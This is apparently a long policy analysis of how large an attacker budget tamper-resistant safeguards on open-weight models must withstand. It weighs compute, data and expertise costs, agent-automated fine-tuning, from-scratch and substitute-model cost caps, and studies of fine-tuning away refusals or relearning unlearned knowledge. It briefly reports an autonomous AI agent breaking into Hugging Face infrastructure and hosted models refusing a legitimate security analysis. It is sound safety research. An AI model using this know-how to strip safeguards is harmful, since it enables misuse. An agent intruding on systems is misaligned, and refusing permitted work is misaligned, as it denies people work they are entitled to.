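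Unlike rented compute hours, which each fine-tuning run uses up, a dataset can be reused for any number of runs and by any number of attackers. A graduate student in the right field may already have a folder of relevant papers. A budget that includes the full cost of building a dataset from scratch therefore overstates the obstacle for some of the attackers who matter most.

The *Deep Ignorance* attack was harsher in one respect than a real one would be, because its fine-tuning data included the papers that the WMDP test questions were drawn from. A real attacker could not expect such a close match between data and goal. But the attack was also milder than it could have been, because the attackers used the papers as they were instead of rewriting them as questions and answers or practical lessons, which might have taught the model more per token.

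Another language model could do that rewriting, or supply the text outright. If synthetic data works, the price of a dataset could fall to the price of generating it. The evidence so far is thin:

- O'Brien and colleagues tried synthetic text as a defence. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers with false information and added the results to the last phase of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test when it should have lowered them. False documents cannot teach correct facts, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had merely become better at guessing answers to biology questions.
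- *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) includes an attack on an image generator that the defender had trained to resist learning an artist's style. The attacker's entire dataset was 20 images that another model had generated. Anyone can see whether a picture has the right style, though, whereas a layperson cannot check a generated laboratory protocol.
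- *Genotypic Triggers* (2026) cites work on models of DNA sequences whose developers had filtered out viruses. Fine-tuning on viral data partly restored the missing capabilities. That data was real, but it is a kind that scientists routinely publish, so attackers would not need to write or commission it.

This evidence suggests that the cost of data varies greatly by field, and that a cost estimate for biology papers should not be used for images or genomes. It does not establish that synthetic text can restore hazardous scientific knowledge to a filtered language model.

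An experiment could settle much of the question. Researchers would fine-tune copies of the same filtered model, with the same compute, on several harmless stand-ins for hazardous data: papers picked by a layperson, papers picked by specialists, and text generated by another model. They would record the money and hours spent on each set. Another copy, trained on text with deliberately false facts, would show how much of any improvement came from familiarity with the test. If the layperson's papers or the generated text worked about as well as the specialists' papers, data would not be much of a bottleneck. The final measure should include a practical task as well as multiple-choice questions, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original WMDP-Bio test.

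Until someone runs such an experiment, a budget should list data separately from compute and specify how many distinct tokens the attacker is assumed to have, what kind of source they come from and who selected them. Adding the two costs together would obscure a certain $100 for compute behind an uncertain $50,000 for data.

### Expertise and what AI agents now supply

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, scores attacks partly by the expertise they require. An attack that a layperson could carry out gets 0 points for expertise and one that needs multiple experts gets 8, according to *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a presentation by the secure-device industry body GlobalPlatform. Scoring the removal of a model's safeguards would require two such scales, one for skill in machine learning and one for knowledge of the harmful field,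 as in Zhang's matrix.

Machine-learning skill mostly affects the other entries in the budget. A skilled attacker needs fewer attempts, gets more work out of each rented chip and prepares better data. AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code over many steps, have recently made it much less safe for rule-makers to assume that most attackers lack this skill.

Rank and colleagues measured how well agents fine-tune other models without help. Each agent received a small model straight from pre-training, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100. It had to find or make its own code and training data. In results from March 2026, the models fine-tuned by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% over seven tests, compared with 7.5% for the untouched models and 51.1% for the versions fine-tuned by the models' own developers. Six months earlier, Claude Sonnet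 4.5 had reached 9.9%.

Agents did much better on some narrow goals. One brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own fine-tuned version. They did worst where the model needed more knowledge or reasoning. On a set of graduate-level science questions, most of the agents' models scored no higher than the 25% expected from guessing. In one run that Rank and colleagues describe, an agent recovered from a training job that ran out of time, fixed a software error and raised a model's score on a programming test from 0% to 37%. The agent's fees came to $4.62, and each task used at most about $30 of chip time.

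By November 2026 the scores were far higher. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a system in which several agents plan and test training strategies, scored 39.02 on the same benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.23 using the company's standard coding tool. *AutoTrainess* (2026) improved agents' results by giving them human know-how about data, training and evaluation as reusable instructions. For an attack budget, this means an expert can package their experience for people who lack it.

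Attackers may not need a company's permission either. A hosted agent can refuse to help, and its provider can close the account. But *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter open-weight model that became competitive with GLM-5.2, which is about twenty times larger, after training on records of other agents' fine-tuning work. Anyone with suitable hardware could run an agent of that size privately.

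None of these studies tested whether agents could defeat a safeguard, and a defence built to disrupt fine-tuning might confuse an agent that copes well with ordinary models. But the results do suggest which safeguards are at risk. Getting a model to stop refusing is a narrow change in behaviour with an obvious measure of success, much like the tasks at which agents beat professional developers. Restoring filtered scientific knowledge is more like the science questions, on which agents achieved little in ten hours. So agents probably replace most of the expertise an attacker needs to undo refusal training, but less of the expertise needed to undo data filtering.

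Testers would be safest assuming competent machine-learning skill at every tier, even those with novice attackers, and varying only the knowledge of the harmful field. An agent can supply this skill for tens of dollars per attempt, so leaving it out of a low-tier budget would save testers very little and could make a weak safeguard look strong.

### One score or separate limits

The Common Criteria combines an attacker's resources into a single "attack potential". The official evaluation method, from Common Criteria (2022), defines four levels: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High. The level of scrutiny chosen for a product determines how strong an attacker the evaluators must imitate. At the two lowest of the five levels of scrutiny, they attack the product with Basic potential, and at the highest, with High. A tiered rule for open-weight models needs a similar link between the level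 of assurance and the strength of the attacker.

EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* lists the five factors behind the score: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. GlobalPlatform gives the range of points for the first four:

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 (under a week) | 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layperson) | 8 (multiple experts) |
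| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (critical secrets) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |

Evaluators add up the points. *Risk management-based security evaluation model for telemedicine systems* uses a version in which an attack that scores up to 9 points requires Basic attack potential, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more beyond High.

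This scale gives odd results when applied unchanged to open-weight models. The weights are public and the attacker can work on them indefinitely, so two of the factors add no points. If rented chips count as standard equipment, which also adds no points, only time and expertise remain. An attack that took several experts just under a week would get 8 points for expertise and 1 for time, and its total of 9 would count as Basic, the level of the weakest attacker. A layperson who kept trying for more than six months would get 19 points, one short of High. The scale was built for products that rely heavily on secrets and physical protection, and a version for model weights would have to replace those factors with compute and data.

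The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) changes the method by scoring the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition, which can become easy once somebody publishes a script. It then adds the two scores. Separate scores are useful for an open-weight model, but adding them is misleading. Later attackers can download the weights that the first one modified, so a high total would describe only the first attacker. The European Union's version, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), also rates how the attacker gets access to a card, an obstacle that doesn't exist for open-weight models.

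A single score makes it easy to rank safeguards and write a rule, since each tier needs only one number. But it treats resources as interchangeable. Suppose restoring a filtered model's lost capabilities takes $100 of computing and a dataset that would cost $50,000 to assemble. The combined cost is $50,100, but a specialist who already has the data would spend only $100.

If compute, data of a stated quality, expertise and weeks of work each have a separate limit, a safeguard has to withstand every attack that stays within all four. A reader can then see which resource the safeguard depends on. But an attack slightly over one limit falls outside the budget, however little it needs of the other resources. If the compute limit were $1,000, a safeguard that failed against a $1,100 attack using no special data would still pass.

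Testing against more than one attacker per tier reduces this problem. One might have plenty of compute but only public text that a layperson could find, and another might have little money but a specialist's collection of papers. Both would have competent help with fine-tuning, from a person or an agent. The safeguard would have to withstand both attackers, so strength against one could not make up for weakness against the other.

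## Pegging the budget to the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch

The cost of training an equivalent model from scratch is a natural upper limit on the attacker budget a safeguard should withstand. An attacker has no reason to spend $50 million removing a safeguard if $20 million would train an equally capable model that never had one. Separate limits for compute, data and expertise don't provide this ceiling, because a rule-maker could set each one as high as they liked.

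Let C be the circumvention cost, S the from-scratch cost and N(B), as before, the number of willing attackers whose means exceed B. An attacker can take the cheaper route, so the number who can afford the capability is N(min(C, S)). Making the safeguard stronger reduces that number only until C reaches S. After that, more tamper resistance takes up the developer's training time, and perhaps reduces the model's general ability, without stopping any more attackers.

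This is strictly true only if S includes everything that training requires. Pre-training a large model takes a team that can keep thousands of chips working for weeks, whereas an AI agent can already supply much of the skill needed for fine-tuning. An attacker with $30 million but no such team might spend it all on fine-tuning, even if a skilled group could train the model for $20 million. A safeguard that withstands somewhat more than S dollars of fine-tuning could therefore still stop a few people.

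### Three meanings of "from scratch"

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposed making harmful fine-tuning require so many examples, or so much compute, that an attacker "would rather start from scratch". Its method simulated an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusted the weights so that the simulated attack went badly. In a small experiment, an early type of language model kept its ability to classify people's professions but largely resisted adaptation to identifying their gender. Simpler adversarial training did not much increase the data or compute an attacker needed.

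*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) explicitly aims to make fine-tuning a protected model take as much work as training one from scratch. It treats training from scratch as the attacker's worst case, because an attacker who gets a poorer result from the protected model can abandon it. An attacker who does better than training from scratch, but worse than fine-tuning an unprotected model, has partly succeeded. SOPHON alternates between two kinds of training. One simulates up to 50 rounds of fine-tuning on a restricted task and adjusts the weights so that such fine-tuning makes little progress. The other preserves the model's performance on its original task. In tests on seven restricted tasks and six model designs, fine-tuning the protected models took about as much work as training from scratch, or more.

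These early results came from small language models, image classifiers and image generators. They show that the goal is coherent, but they are weak evidence that a developer could reach it with a large language model. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood attacks that used only 0.055% of the original training compute.

In both early papers, training "from scratch" also costs much less than it would for a general-purpose model. Deng and colleagues compared fine-tuning with training a fresh network on the restricted task alone, so their attacker did not have to reproduce everything the released model could do. A rule that required resistance "comparable to training from scratch" would have to specify whether it meant training a narrow model or a full replacement, since the costs could differ by several orders of magnitude.

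Research on unlearning uses another baseline, a model retrained without the unwanted data. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) treats this retraining as the gold standard for image models and measures how long an unlearned model takes to relearn the data. Retraining required the most resources of the methods it compared, but the defender does the retraining. The attacker only has to teach the missing material to a model that already has every other ability.

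Many unlearned models fall well short even of this baseline. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning cut a six-billion-parameter model's score on the material to be forgotten from 78.9 to 0, and further training brought it back to 78.2. Prompting tricks and compressing the weights did not restore the material, so a tester who tried only those would have thought it was gone.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) uses small chess-playing models to compare unlearned skills with skills a model never had. Some models learned how to respond when their king was in check and then had that skill unlearned. Others were never trained on those positions. When both kinds were trained further on data that still left out the answers for such positions, models unlearned by one common method reached a competence of 0.81 to 0.91 within 12 steps. The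 never-taught models' competence changed by less than 0.03.

This supports leaving hazardous material out of the training data, but the filtering has to be thorough. Among the smallest chess models, those that had seen 3% of the relevant answers later needed a quarter as much training to acquire the skill as those that had seen none. If language models behave similarly, a filter that misses a few percent of the hazardous documents could lose much of its value.

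The comparison also suggests a limit on what removing knowledge can achieve. Even with a perfect filter, an attacker still has a capable general model and only has to teach it one subject, which should cost far less than training the whole model. To bring the attacker's cost close to that of training from scratch, a developer would probably have to make the model bad at learning the subject, as Henderson and colleagues and Deng and colleagues tried to do.

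### $1 million, or 1% to 10% of training cost

The clearest proposal for turning the from-scratch cost into a budget comes from an exchange on an internet forum. Domenic Rosati, an AI safety researcher at Dalhousie University in Canada, had published a post there, *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety*, which proposed research into making it impossible, hard or expensive to train a model towards specified behaviour. The post credited *Self-Destructing Models* with introducing Rosati's group to the problem. It distinguished strong methods, which would prevent such training in principle, from weak ones, which only make it more expensive, and asked how to measure and guarantee the added expense. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, by Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, based its formal conditions for a successful defence on the attacker's training budget.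 Neither the post nor the summary of those conditions set a figure for that budget.

A commenter asked what attack budget Rosati had in mind. One of Rosati's papers had tested a single pass through 10,000 samples, which the commenter considered tiny compared with pre-training. The commenter then suggested two budgets:

- Against an open-source community trying to remove a model's safety training, the budget could be at least $1 million, and perhaps much more.
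- Against China or large terrorist groups, it should probably be closer to 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch.

The commenter had thought about how to defend against the second group and found no promising approach. They were also pessimistic about making a model hard to fine-tune for any purpose. That should be easier than blocking fine-tuning only on harmful subjects, because the defence would not have to preserve harmless fine-tuning.

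Rosati called the point critical, said the group had no particular budget in mind, and agreed that the attacks in the paper were "baby" sized. Nobody had worked out how a defence's strength relates to the budget needed to overcome it. Rosati also agreed that such defences would not affect groups able to train a model from scratch, but thought it still worthwhile to stop everyone with less money.

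Rosati then described a future in which defences near the from-scratch limit would be especially valuable. Models might cost billions or trillions of dollars to train, and governments might oversee computing closely enough to detect anyone training one. Even an attacker with enough money could not then train a replacement in secret, so tampering with a released model might be the only practical option. In the notation above, oversight would raise S, which would then include the risk of discovery as well as the price of the chips.

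The exchange gives almost no reasoning for the numbers, so they are better treated as informed guesses than as a standard. The $1 million figure is plausible for a community because its members can pool money and skill, and one success serves everyone who downloads the result. The percentage is harder to justify, because a terrorist group's budget doesn't grow when a developer spends more on training. A share of training cost is a sensible measure of how far a defence removes the cheaper alternative to training from scratch, but it matches the attacker's budget only by coincidence.

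### The calculation for a large open-weight model

Inkling, an open-weight model that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, is a convenient size for checking these percentages. According to Willison's *Inkling* (2026), the model has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token, and its developer trained it on 45 trillion tokens. The figures below use only these numbers and are not evidence about Inkling's hazards or safeguards.

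At six operations per active parameter and token, training takes

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed, would need 7.7 million hours for this run. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $15 million. That price is slightly lower than the $2.50 to $3 that Rank and colleagues assumed for renting an H100, so the table gives both.

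| Share of training compute | FLOP | Tokens | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Cost at $2.50–$3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 × 10^25 | 45 trillion | $15 million | $19–$23 million |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.5 trillion | $1.5 million | $1.9–$2.3 million |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10^23 | 450 billion | $150,000 | $190,000–$230,000 |

For a model of this size, the commenter's two budgets are in the wrong order, because the open-source community's $1 million is about five times the lower end of the range for states and large terrorist groups. The two figures are equal only when training from scratch costs $100 million, so the percentages suit the most expensive models better than a typical open release. A rule could avoid this reversal by requiring the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of the from-scratch cost.

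Even a budget of 1% of the from-scratch cost would be a severe test by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used 305 million tokens, while a 1% budget would cover 450 billion, nearly 1,500 times as many. Running their attack on a model with 41 billion active parameters would take about 52 chip-hours at the same efficiency and cost roughly $100 to $160, less than 0.001% of the from-scratch cost. Research code could easily take several times as long, but the attack would still cost far less than the 1% budget.

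Using the whole 1% budget on the biology papers from that attack would take 3,000 passes through them. Unless a budget set as a percentage also specifies the data, a developer could meet it by repeating a small dataset until more training had no effect.

### What the price of the final run leaves out

The $15 million covers one successful pass through the training data. It excludes staff, the experiments that settled the model's design, failed runs, collecting and cleaning 45 trillion tokens, and the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Willison notes that Inkling's data included text, images, audio and video, and that some of it came from third parties, so outsiders might not be able to get the same data at any price. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which suggests how much larger the full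 cost can be, although Thinking Machines does not describe Inkling as the strongest model available.

An attacker would not have to spend as much as the developer did. They could use published designs and skip many of the experiments, but would still need a capable team and would probably waste some training runs. The attacker's from-scratch cost should therefore fall between the cost of the final run and the developer's total spending. That range could easily span a factor of ten, as wide as the commenter's range from 1% to 10%.

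A rule also has to state which parameters it counts. If an official used all 975 billion parameters instead of the 41 billion active ones, the same formula would put training at about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP and $370 million. The 1% budget would rise from $150,000 to $3.7 million without any change to the model.

### Legal lines drawn for another purpose

Lawmakers have already used fractions of training compute for a different purpose, which is to decide who is responsible for a modified model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

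The bill prohibited releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It also required developers to test for risks from later modifications. A developer might therefore have had to consider fine-tuning attacks using up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This resembles an attack budget, but the bill required reasonable care, not safeguards that would survive an attack of that size.

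The wording makes even that reading uncertain. One clause covers copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. If that phrase refers to the actual fine-tuning, the clause excludes every attack that costs $10 million or less. It may instead refer to the price of the full 3 × 10^25 operations, which would make more sense given the bill's purpose.

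Under the indicative test in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if they use more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model of Inkling's size, that threshold is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost $5 million to $8 million.

California's fixed line would have treated the same model very differently. At 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, it would not have been a covered model, and the fine-tuning line is nearly three times its training compute. Both lines are also far above what an attacker needs, because they were meant to identify modifications large enough to produce something like a new model. Removing a refusal can take only a hundred examples. A rule-maker who used either number as an attack budget would be requiring safeguards to withstand far more fine-tuning than any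 known safeguard for language models has withstood, without having considered which attackers could afford that much compute.

The California bill included a modest form of the oversight in Rosati's scenario. It would have required companies running large computing clusters to assess whether customers buying enough compute to train a covered model intended to do so. A purchase of 10^26 FLOP would have triggered the check. Neither training a model of Inkling's size nor an attack using 1% of that model's training compute would have reached this threshold. A hundred chips could finish the attack in about a month. Training a replacement in the same time would take ten thousand chips, which authorities would notice much more easily, so oversight of computing could make tampering more attractive relative to training from scratch.

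Anthropic came closer to setting the budget as a percentage of training cost in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy placed a model in a higher hazard tier if the model had specified dangerous capabilities, or could gain them through fine-tuning, better prompts, access to tools or other work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. The policy said refusal-style safety training could "almost certainly be fine-tuned away" within the 1%, so this training probably could not keep a model out of the tier. It also warned that a model in that tier might be unable to pass the required safety tests if its weights were public.

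This 1% limit determined how to classify a model. It was not a standard for safeguards, but it had a similar effect for data filtering. A filtered model that stayed harmless after every attack costing less than the limit would have remained below the misuse threshold, provided it had never been dangerous during training. In 2024, the limit was replaced by a standard based on the effort expected of adversaries, which starts from the attacker's resources instead of the developer's costs.

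### When a cheaper model would do

The ceiling argument depends on what the attacker would train instead. Someone who wants help with a pathogen doesn't need Inkling's ability to interpret audio and video, or most of its languages and general knowledge. Suppose a specialist model with a tenth of the active parameters and a tenth of the training tokens would serve the attacker equally well. Training it would take a hundredth of the compute, so the ceiling would be about $150,000 instead of $15 million. A safeguard built to withstand fine-tuning that costs 10% as much as the original training would then be ten times stronger than necessary.

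How much an attacker can leave out when training a model from scratch depends on the harm. Planning and troubleshooting a complicated project probably requires broad abilities that are expensive to train. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' models would cost roughly $32,000 to $47,000 to train at the prices used here, but even the unfiltered one did poorly on the biology test. Much better data selection would help, but a model that could give useful advice on weapons would presumably cost considerably more.

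Training cost can be a poor guide to the hazard tier of a specialised scientific model, because it measures how much computing the developer used rather than what the model can do. Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on DNA sequences, cost an estimated $10 million to train, and in 2025 scientists used it to design a working virus that infects bacteria. It cannot write an essay or hold a conversation, but it could be more hazardous in its own field than the Inkling-sized model. A percentage peg would still give it a smaller budget, because training it from scratch costs less.

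The peg also sets a lower standard for developers who train more efficiently. If two developers release equally dangerous models, one trained for $60 million and the other for $15 million, a 10% rule requires the first model's safeguards to withstand $6 million of fine-tuning and the second's only $1.5 million. Attackers would choose the second model. Developers would also have a reason to report the lowest training cost they could defend.

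A rule-maker could remove this inconsistency by basing the budget on the lowest known cost for an outsider to train a model with the same dangerous capability. Both developers would then face the same figure. However, someone would have to estimate the cost of training a model that perhaps nobody has built, and revise the estimate as training methods improve. When a company publishes a more efficient method, the ceiling falls for every model with that capability, including those already released.

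For these reasons, the from-scratch cost is more useful as a cap on the attack budget than as the source of it. If A is the budget of the strongest attacker chosen for a hazard tier and S* is the cheapest from-scratch route to the dangerous capability, the requirement is

B = min(A, S*)

With A at $1 million and S* at $15 million, the safeguard has to withstand $1 million of effort, and the uncertainty about S* hardly matters. If the severity calculation gives $10 billion, the cap reduces the requirement to $15 million. If S* is only $150,000, an attacker with $1 million could train the specialist model instead, and a safeguard that withstands more than $150,000 would mostly hinder people who don't know that training is cheaper.

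## Pegging the budget to the cost of adapting other available models

Training a replacement model from scratch is usually the most expensive alternative to breaking a safeguard. An attacker could also adapt another open-weight model, or get a hosted model to help despite its owner's controls. The argument for pegging the budget to these alternatives is that once one of them is cheaper than breaking the safeguard, strengthening the safeguard further won't stop attackers who know about the cheaper option.

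For one attacker and one level of dangerous capability, let C be the cost of removing this model's safeguard, R the cost of adapting another open-weight model, M the cost of misusing a hosted model and S the from-scratch cost. R includes removing any safeguards the other model has, and M includes getting past account checks and replacing closed accounts. The attacker then needs only

lowest cost = min(C, R, M, S)

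In the following example, which uses invented figures, R is $20,000, M is $60,000 and S is $15 million.

| Cost of removing this model's safeguard (C) | Attacker's cheapest route | What the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Remove the safeguard | $1,000 |
| $10,000 | Remove the safeguard | $10,000 |
| $50,000 | Adapt the other open-weight model | $20,000 |
| $1 million | Adapt the other open-weight model | $20,000 |

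Strengthening the safeguard raises the attacker's cost until C reaches $20,000, the cost of adapting the other open-weight model. Without that model, a stronger safeguard would keep raising the attacker's cost until C reached $60,000, the cost of misusing the hosted model.

### Marginal risk

The peg follows from the idea of marginal risk. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* credits Kapoor and colleagues with the argument that the risk of an open model has to be measured against its substitutes. In terms of attackers, the number who can afford the capability only because of the release is

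N(min(C, R, M, S)) − N(min(R, M, S))

where N(B) is again the number of willing attackers whose means exceed B. This difference falls to zero once C reaches the cheapest alternative. In the example, if ten times the cost leaves a tenth as many attackers, a safeguard that costs $1,000 to remove lets 20 times as many people afford the capability as could before the release.

Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how carefully a developer should examine an open release. A model that exceeds the best closed models gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit. A model that matches them gets standardised tests, and one well below them needs only simplified tests. This comparison is poorly suited to pegging the budget to the cost of adapting other available models, because a model can trail the best closed models and still be the most capable one anyone can download. Tse and colleagues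 note that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with what already exists. Such comparisons are difficult partly because they need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

### What two developers measured

OpenAI has published the most detailed comparison between a tampered open-weight model and its substitutes. Before the company released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Their description of the attacker they imagined is close to an attack budget: strong machine-learning skills, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar sum for computing, but not the means to train a similar model from scratch.

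The researchers first trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with mild tuning the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it on specialist data and taught it to use a web browser. They compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that did not refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High tier.

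The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit biological knowledge and scored lower on OpenAI's three other biology tests. On four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. It was level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge but significantly better than all three open models at troubleshooting laboratory work. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available.

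Fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, and its score on professional-level puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Every version scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues thought the model lacked general skills, such as managing its time and tools, more than knowledge of security. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in these tests, so there was no safeguard to remove.

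Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open models. To estimate roughly what DeepSeek's model could do with a browser, they tested a commercial research tool apparently built on it. An attacker who adapted a rival model as thoroughly as they adapted gpt-oss might get more out of it than these scores suggest, which would make gpt-oss's marginal risk even smaller.

Thinking Machines did a similar study of its Inkling model, described in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, then tested their chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities. It found that they offered no help with these tasks beyond what existing open-weight models offered. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling, two of them for general misuse and dangerous capabilities. The company concluded that the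 release was unlikely to add material risk, but it did not publish the fine-tuned models' scores or the amount of compute used for fine-tuning.

Other results make this conclusion plausible. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scores 63.8% on a test of tasks in a computer terminal, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 scores 82.7%. An attacker who wanted the strongest available model for that kind of work would have had little reason to choose Inkling.

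Both studies measured what a model could do after tampering, but not how much it cost to remove the safeguard, which testers would need to know to set a substitute peg. Two tampered models can be equally capable even if one cost $100 to adapt and the other $100,000. OpenAI assumed a large budget and looked for the highest capability it could reach. To apply the peg, testers would instead have to fix a level of capability and find the least demanding attack that reaches it, first on the new model and then on each substitute.

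### What counts as a substitute

A substitute has to provide the same hazardous capability, and general test scores cannot show whether it does. Kimi K2 could have replaced the fine-tuned gpt-oss for someone who needed tacit biological knowledge, but it was a poorer replacement for help with failed experiments. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* makes a similar distinction in cybersecurity, where a model may be an adequate substitute for finding vulnerabilities but not for carrying out a whole intrusion.

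The substitute must also be available to the same attacker. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, whereas a compressed version of Inkling runs on eight H200s. At $2.50 to $3 per chip-hour, 100 hours of private use would cost $16,000 to $19,200 for Kimi K3 and $2,000 to $2,400 for Inkling. Even if Kimi K3 needed no adaptation, an attacker who could use either model would save money by spending $10,000 to remove a safeguard from Inkling and running that instead. A comparison of substitutes should therefore include the cost of running them for the length of the harmful project.

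Hosted models can also be poor substitutes because they may refuse work they are capable of doing. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. Its security team had a legitimate reason to analyse the attack, but the hosted models it tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

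Finally, the substitute must already be available when the developer releases its model. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026, when anyone could already download the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Amazon had released Ergo before Kimi's weights came out on November 4, it could not have counted Kimi as a current substitute, even if it was confident that Kimi would be released.

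### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models indicates which capabilities attackers can so far get only by misusing a hosted model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap as the time since a public closed model first reached an open model's current score on a general index. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. In May, the research organisation Epoch AI used a different index and put the average lag since January at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a similar lag of 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete.

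Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index in October, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests and models, so the higher October figure does not establish that the gap had widened since July.

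The evidence for biology is much weaker. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an assessment by the non-profit SaferAI that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind two leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. That figure is too imprecise for a rule-maker to use to set a budget for biological hazards.

None of these figures measures how long the first open-weight model with a hazardous capability remains the only one. That interval would matter more for pegging the budget to substitute models, because until a second appears, the first model's safeguards are the main obstacle for people who want to run such a model privately.

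### Different attackers have different substitutes

*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, by Daniel Commey, presents a mathematical model of when withholding a powerful AI model does more good than releasing it. The paper compares how four policies affect sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic adversaries and defenders: keeping the model under the developer's control, giving selected defenders early access before a public release, releasing the weights with safeguards, and releasing them with few restrictions.

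If the developer withholds the model, each sophisticated adversary or defender gets an adequate substitute after a random time. The chance of getting one in the next month stays constant for as long as the person is still looking. With an acquisition rate of λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years. An immediate release increases someone's expected capability at time t, compared with withholding, by

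q × e^(−λt)

where q is the model's usefulness to that person and e^(−λt) is the probability that they would still lack a substitute. The baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, with equal usefulness, the release has therefore added 0.39q for the adversaries and 0.50q for the defenders. For opportunistic attackers who have almost no other route, it adds nearly the full q.

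With a substitute peg, the values of R, M and S depend on the attacker. A state agency may already have an equivalent model, so a safeguard on a new release would hardly affect the agency. If a rule-maker used that agency's costs to set the peg, the budget would be close to zero, and the safeguard would fail to stop people for whom the release is the only practical route.

The rates also give a reason to doubt the sharp cutoff in the cheapest-route calculation, because the rates of independent routes add up when an attacker pursues several at once. Suppose a sophisticated adversary has other routes with a combined rate of 0.95 per year, and removing a new model's safeguard adds a route with a rate of 2 per year. The average wait is 1/2.95 years, or about four months. A safeguard that halves the new route's rate extends the wait to about six months, and a perfect one extends it to nearly 13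 months. In this version, every improvement adds some delay because attackers cannot be sure which route will work first, but substitutes still limit the total delay.

Commey's own model doesn't include this calculation. It assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the default safeguards immediately, so the safeguards deter only opportunistic misuse (by 62% in the baseline) and make legitimate use somewhat harder. The model therefore can't be used to work out how much tampering a safeguard should withstand, though it does show that a safeguard can still be worth having if it fails against experts.

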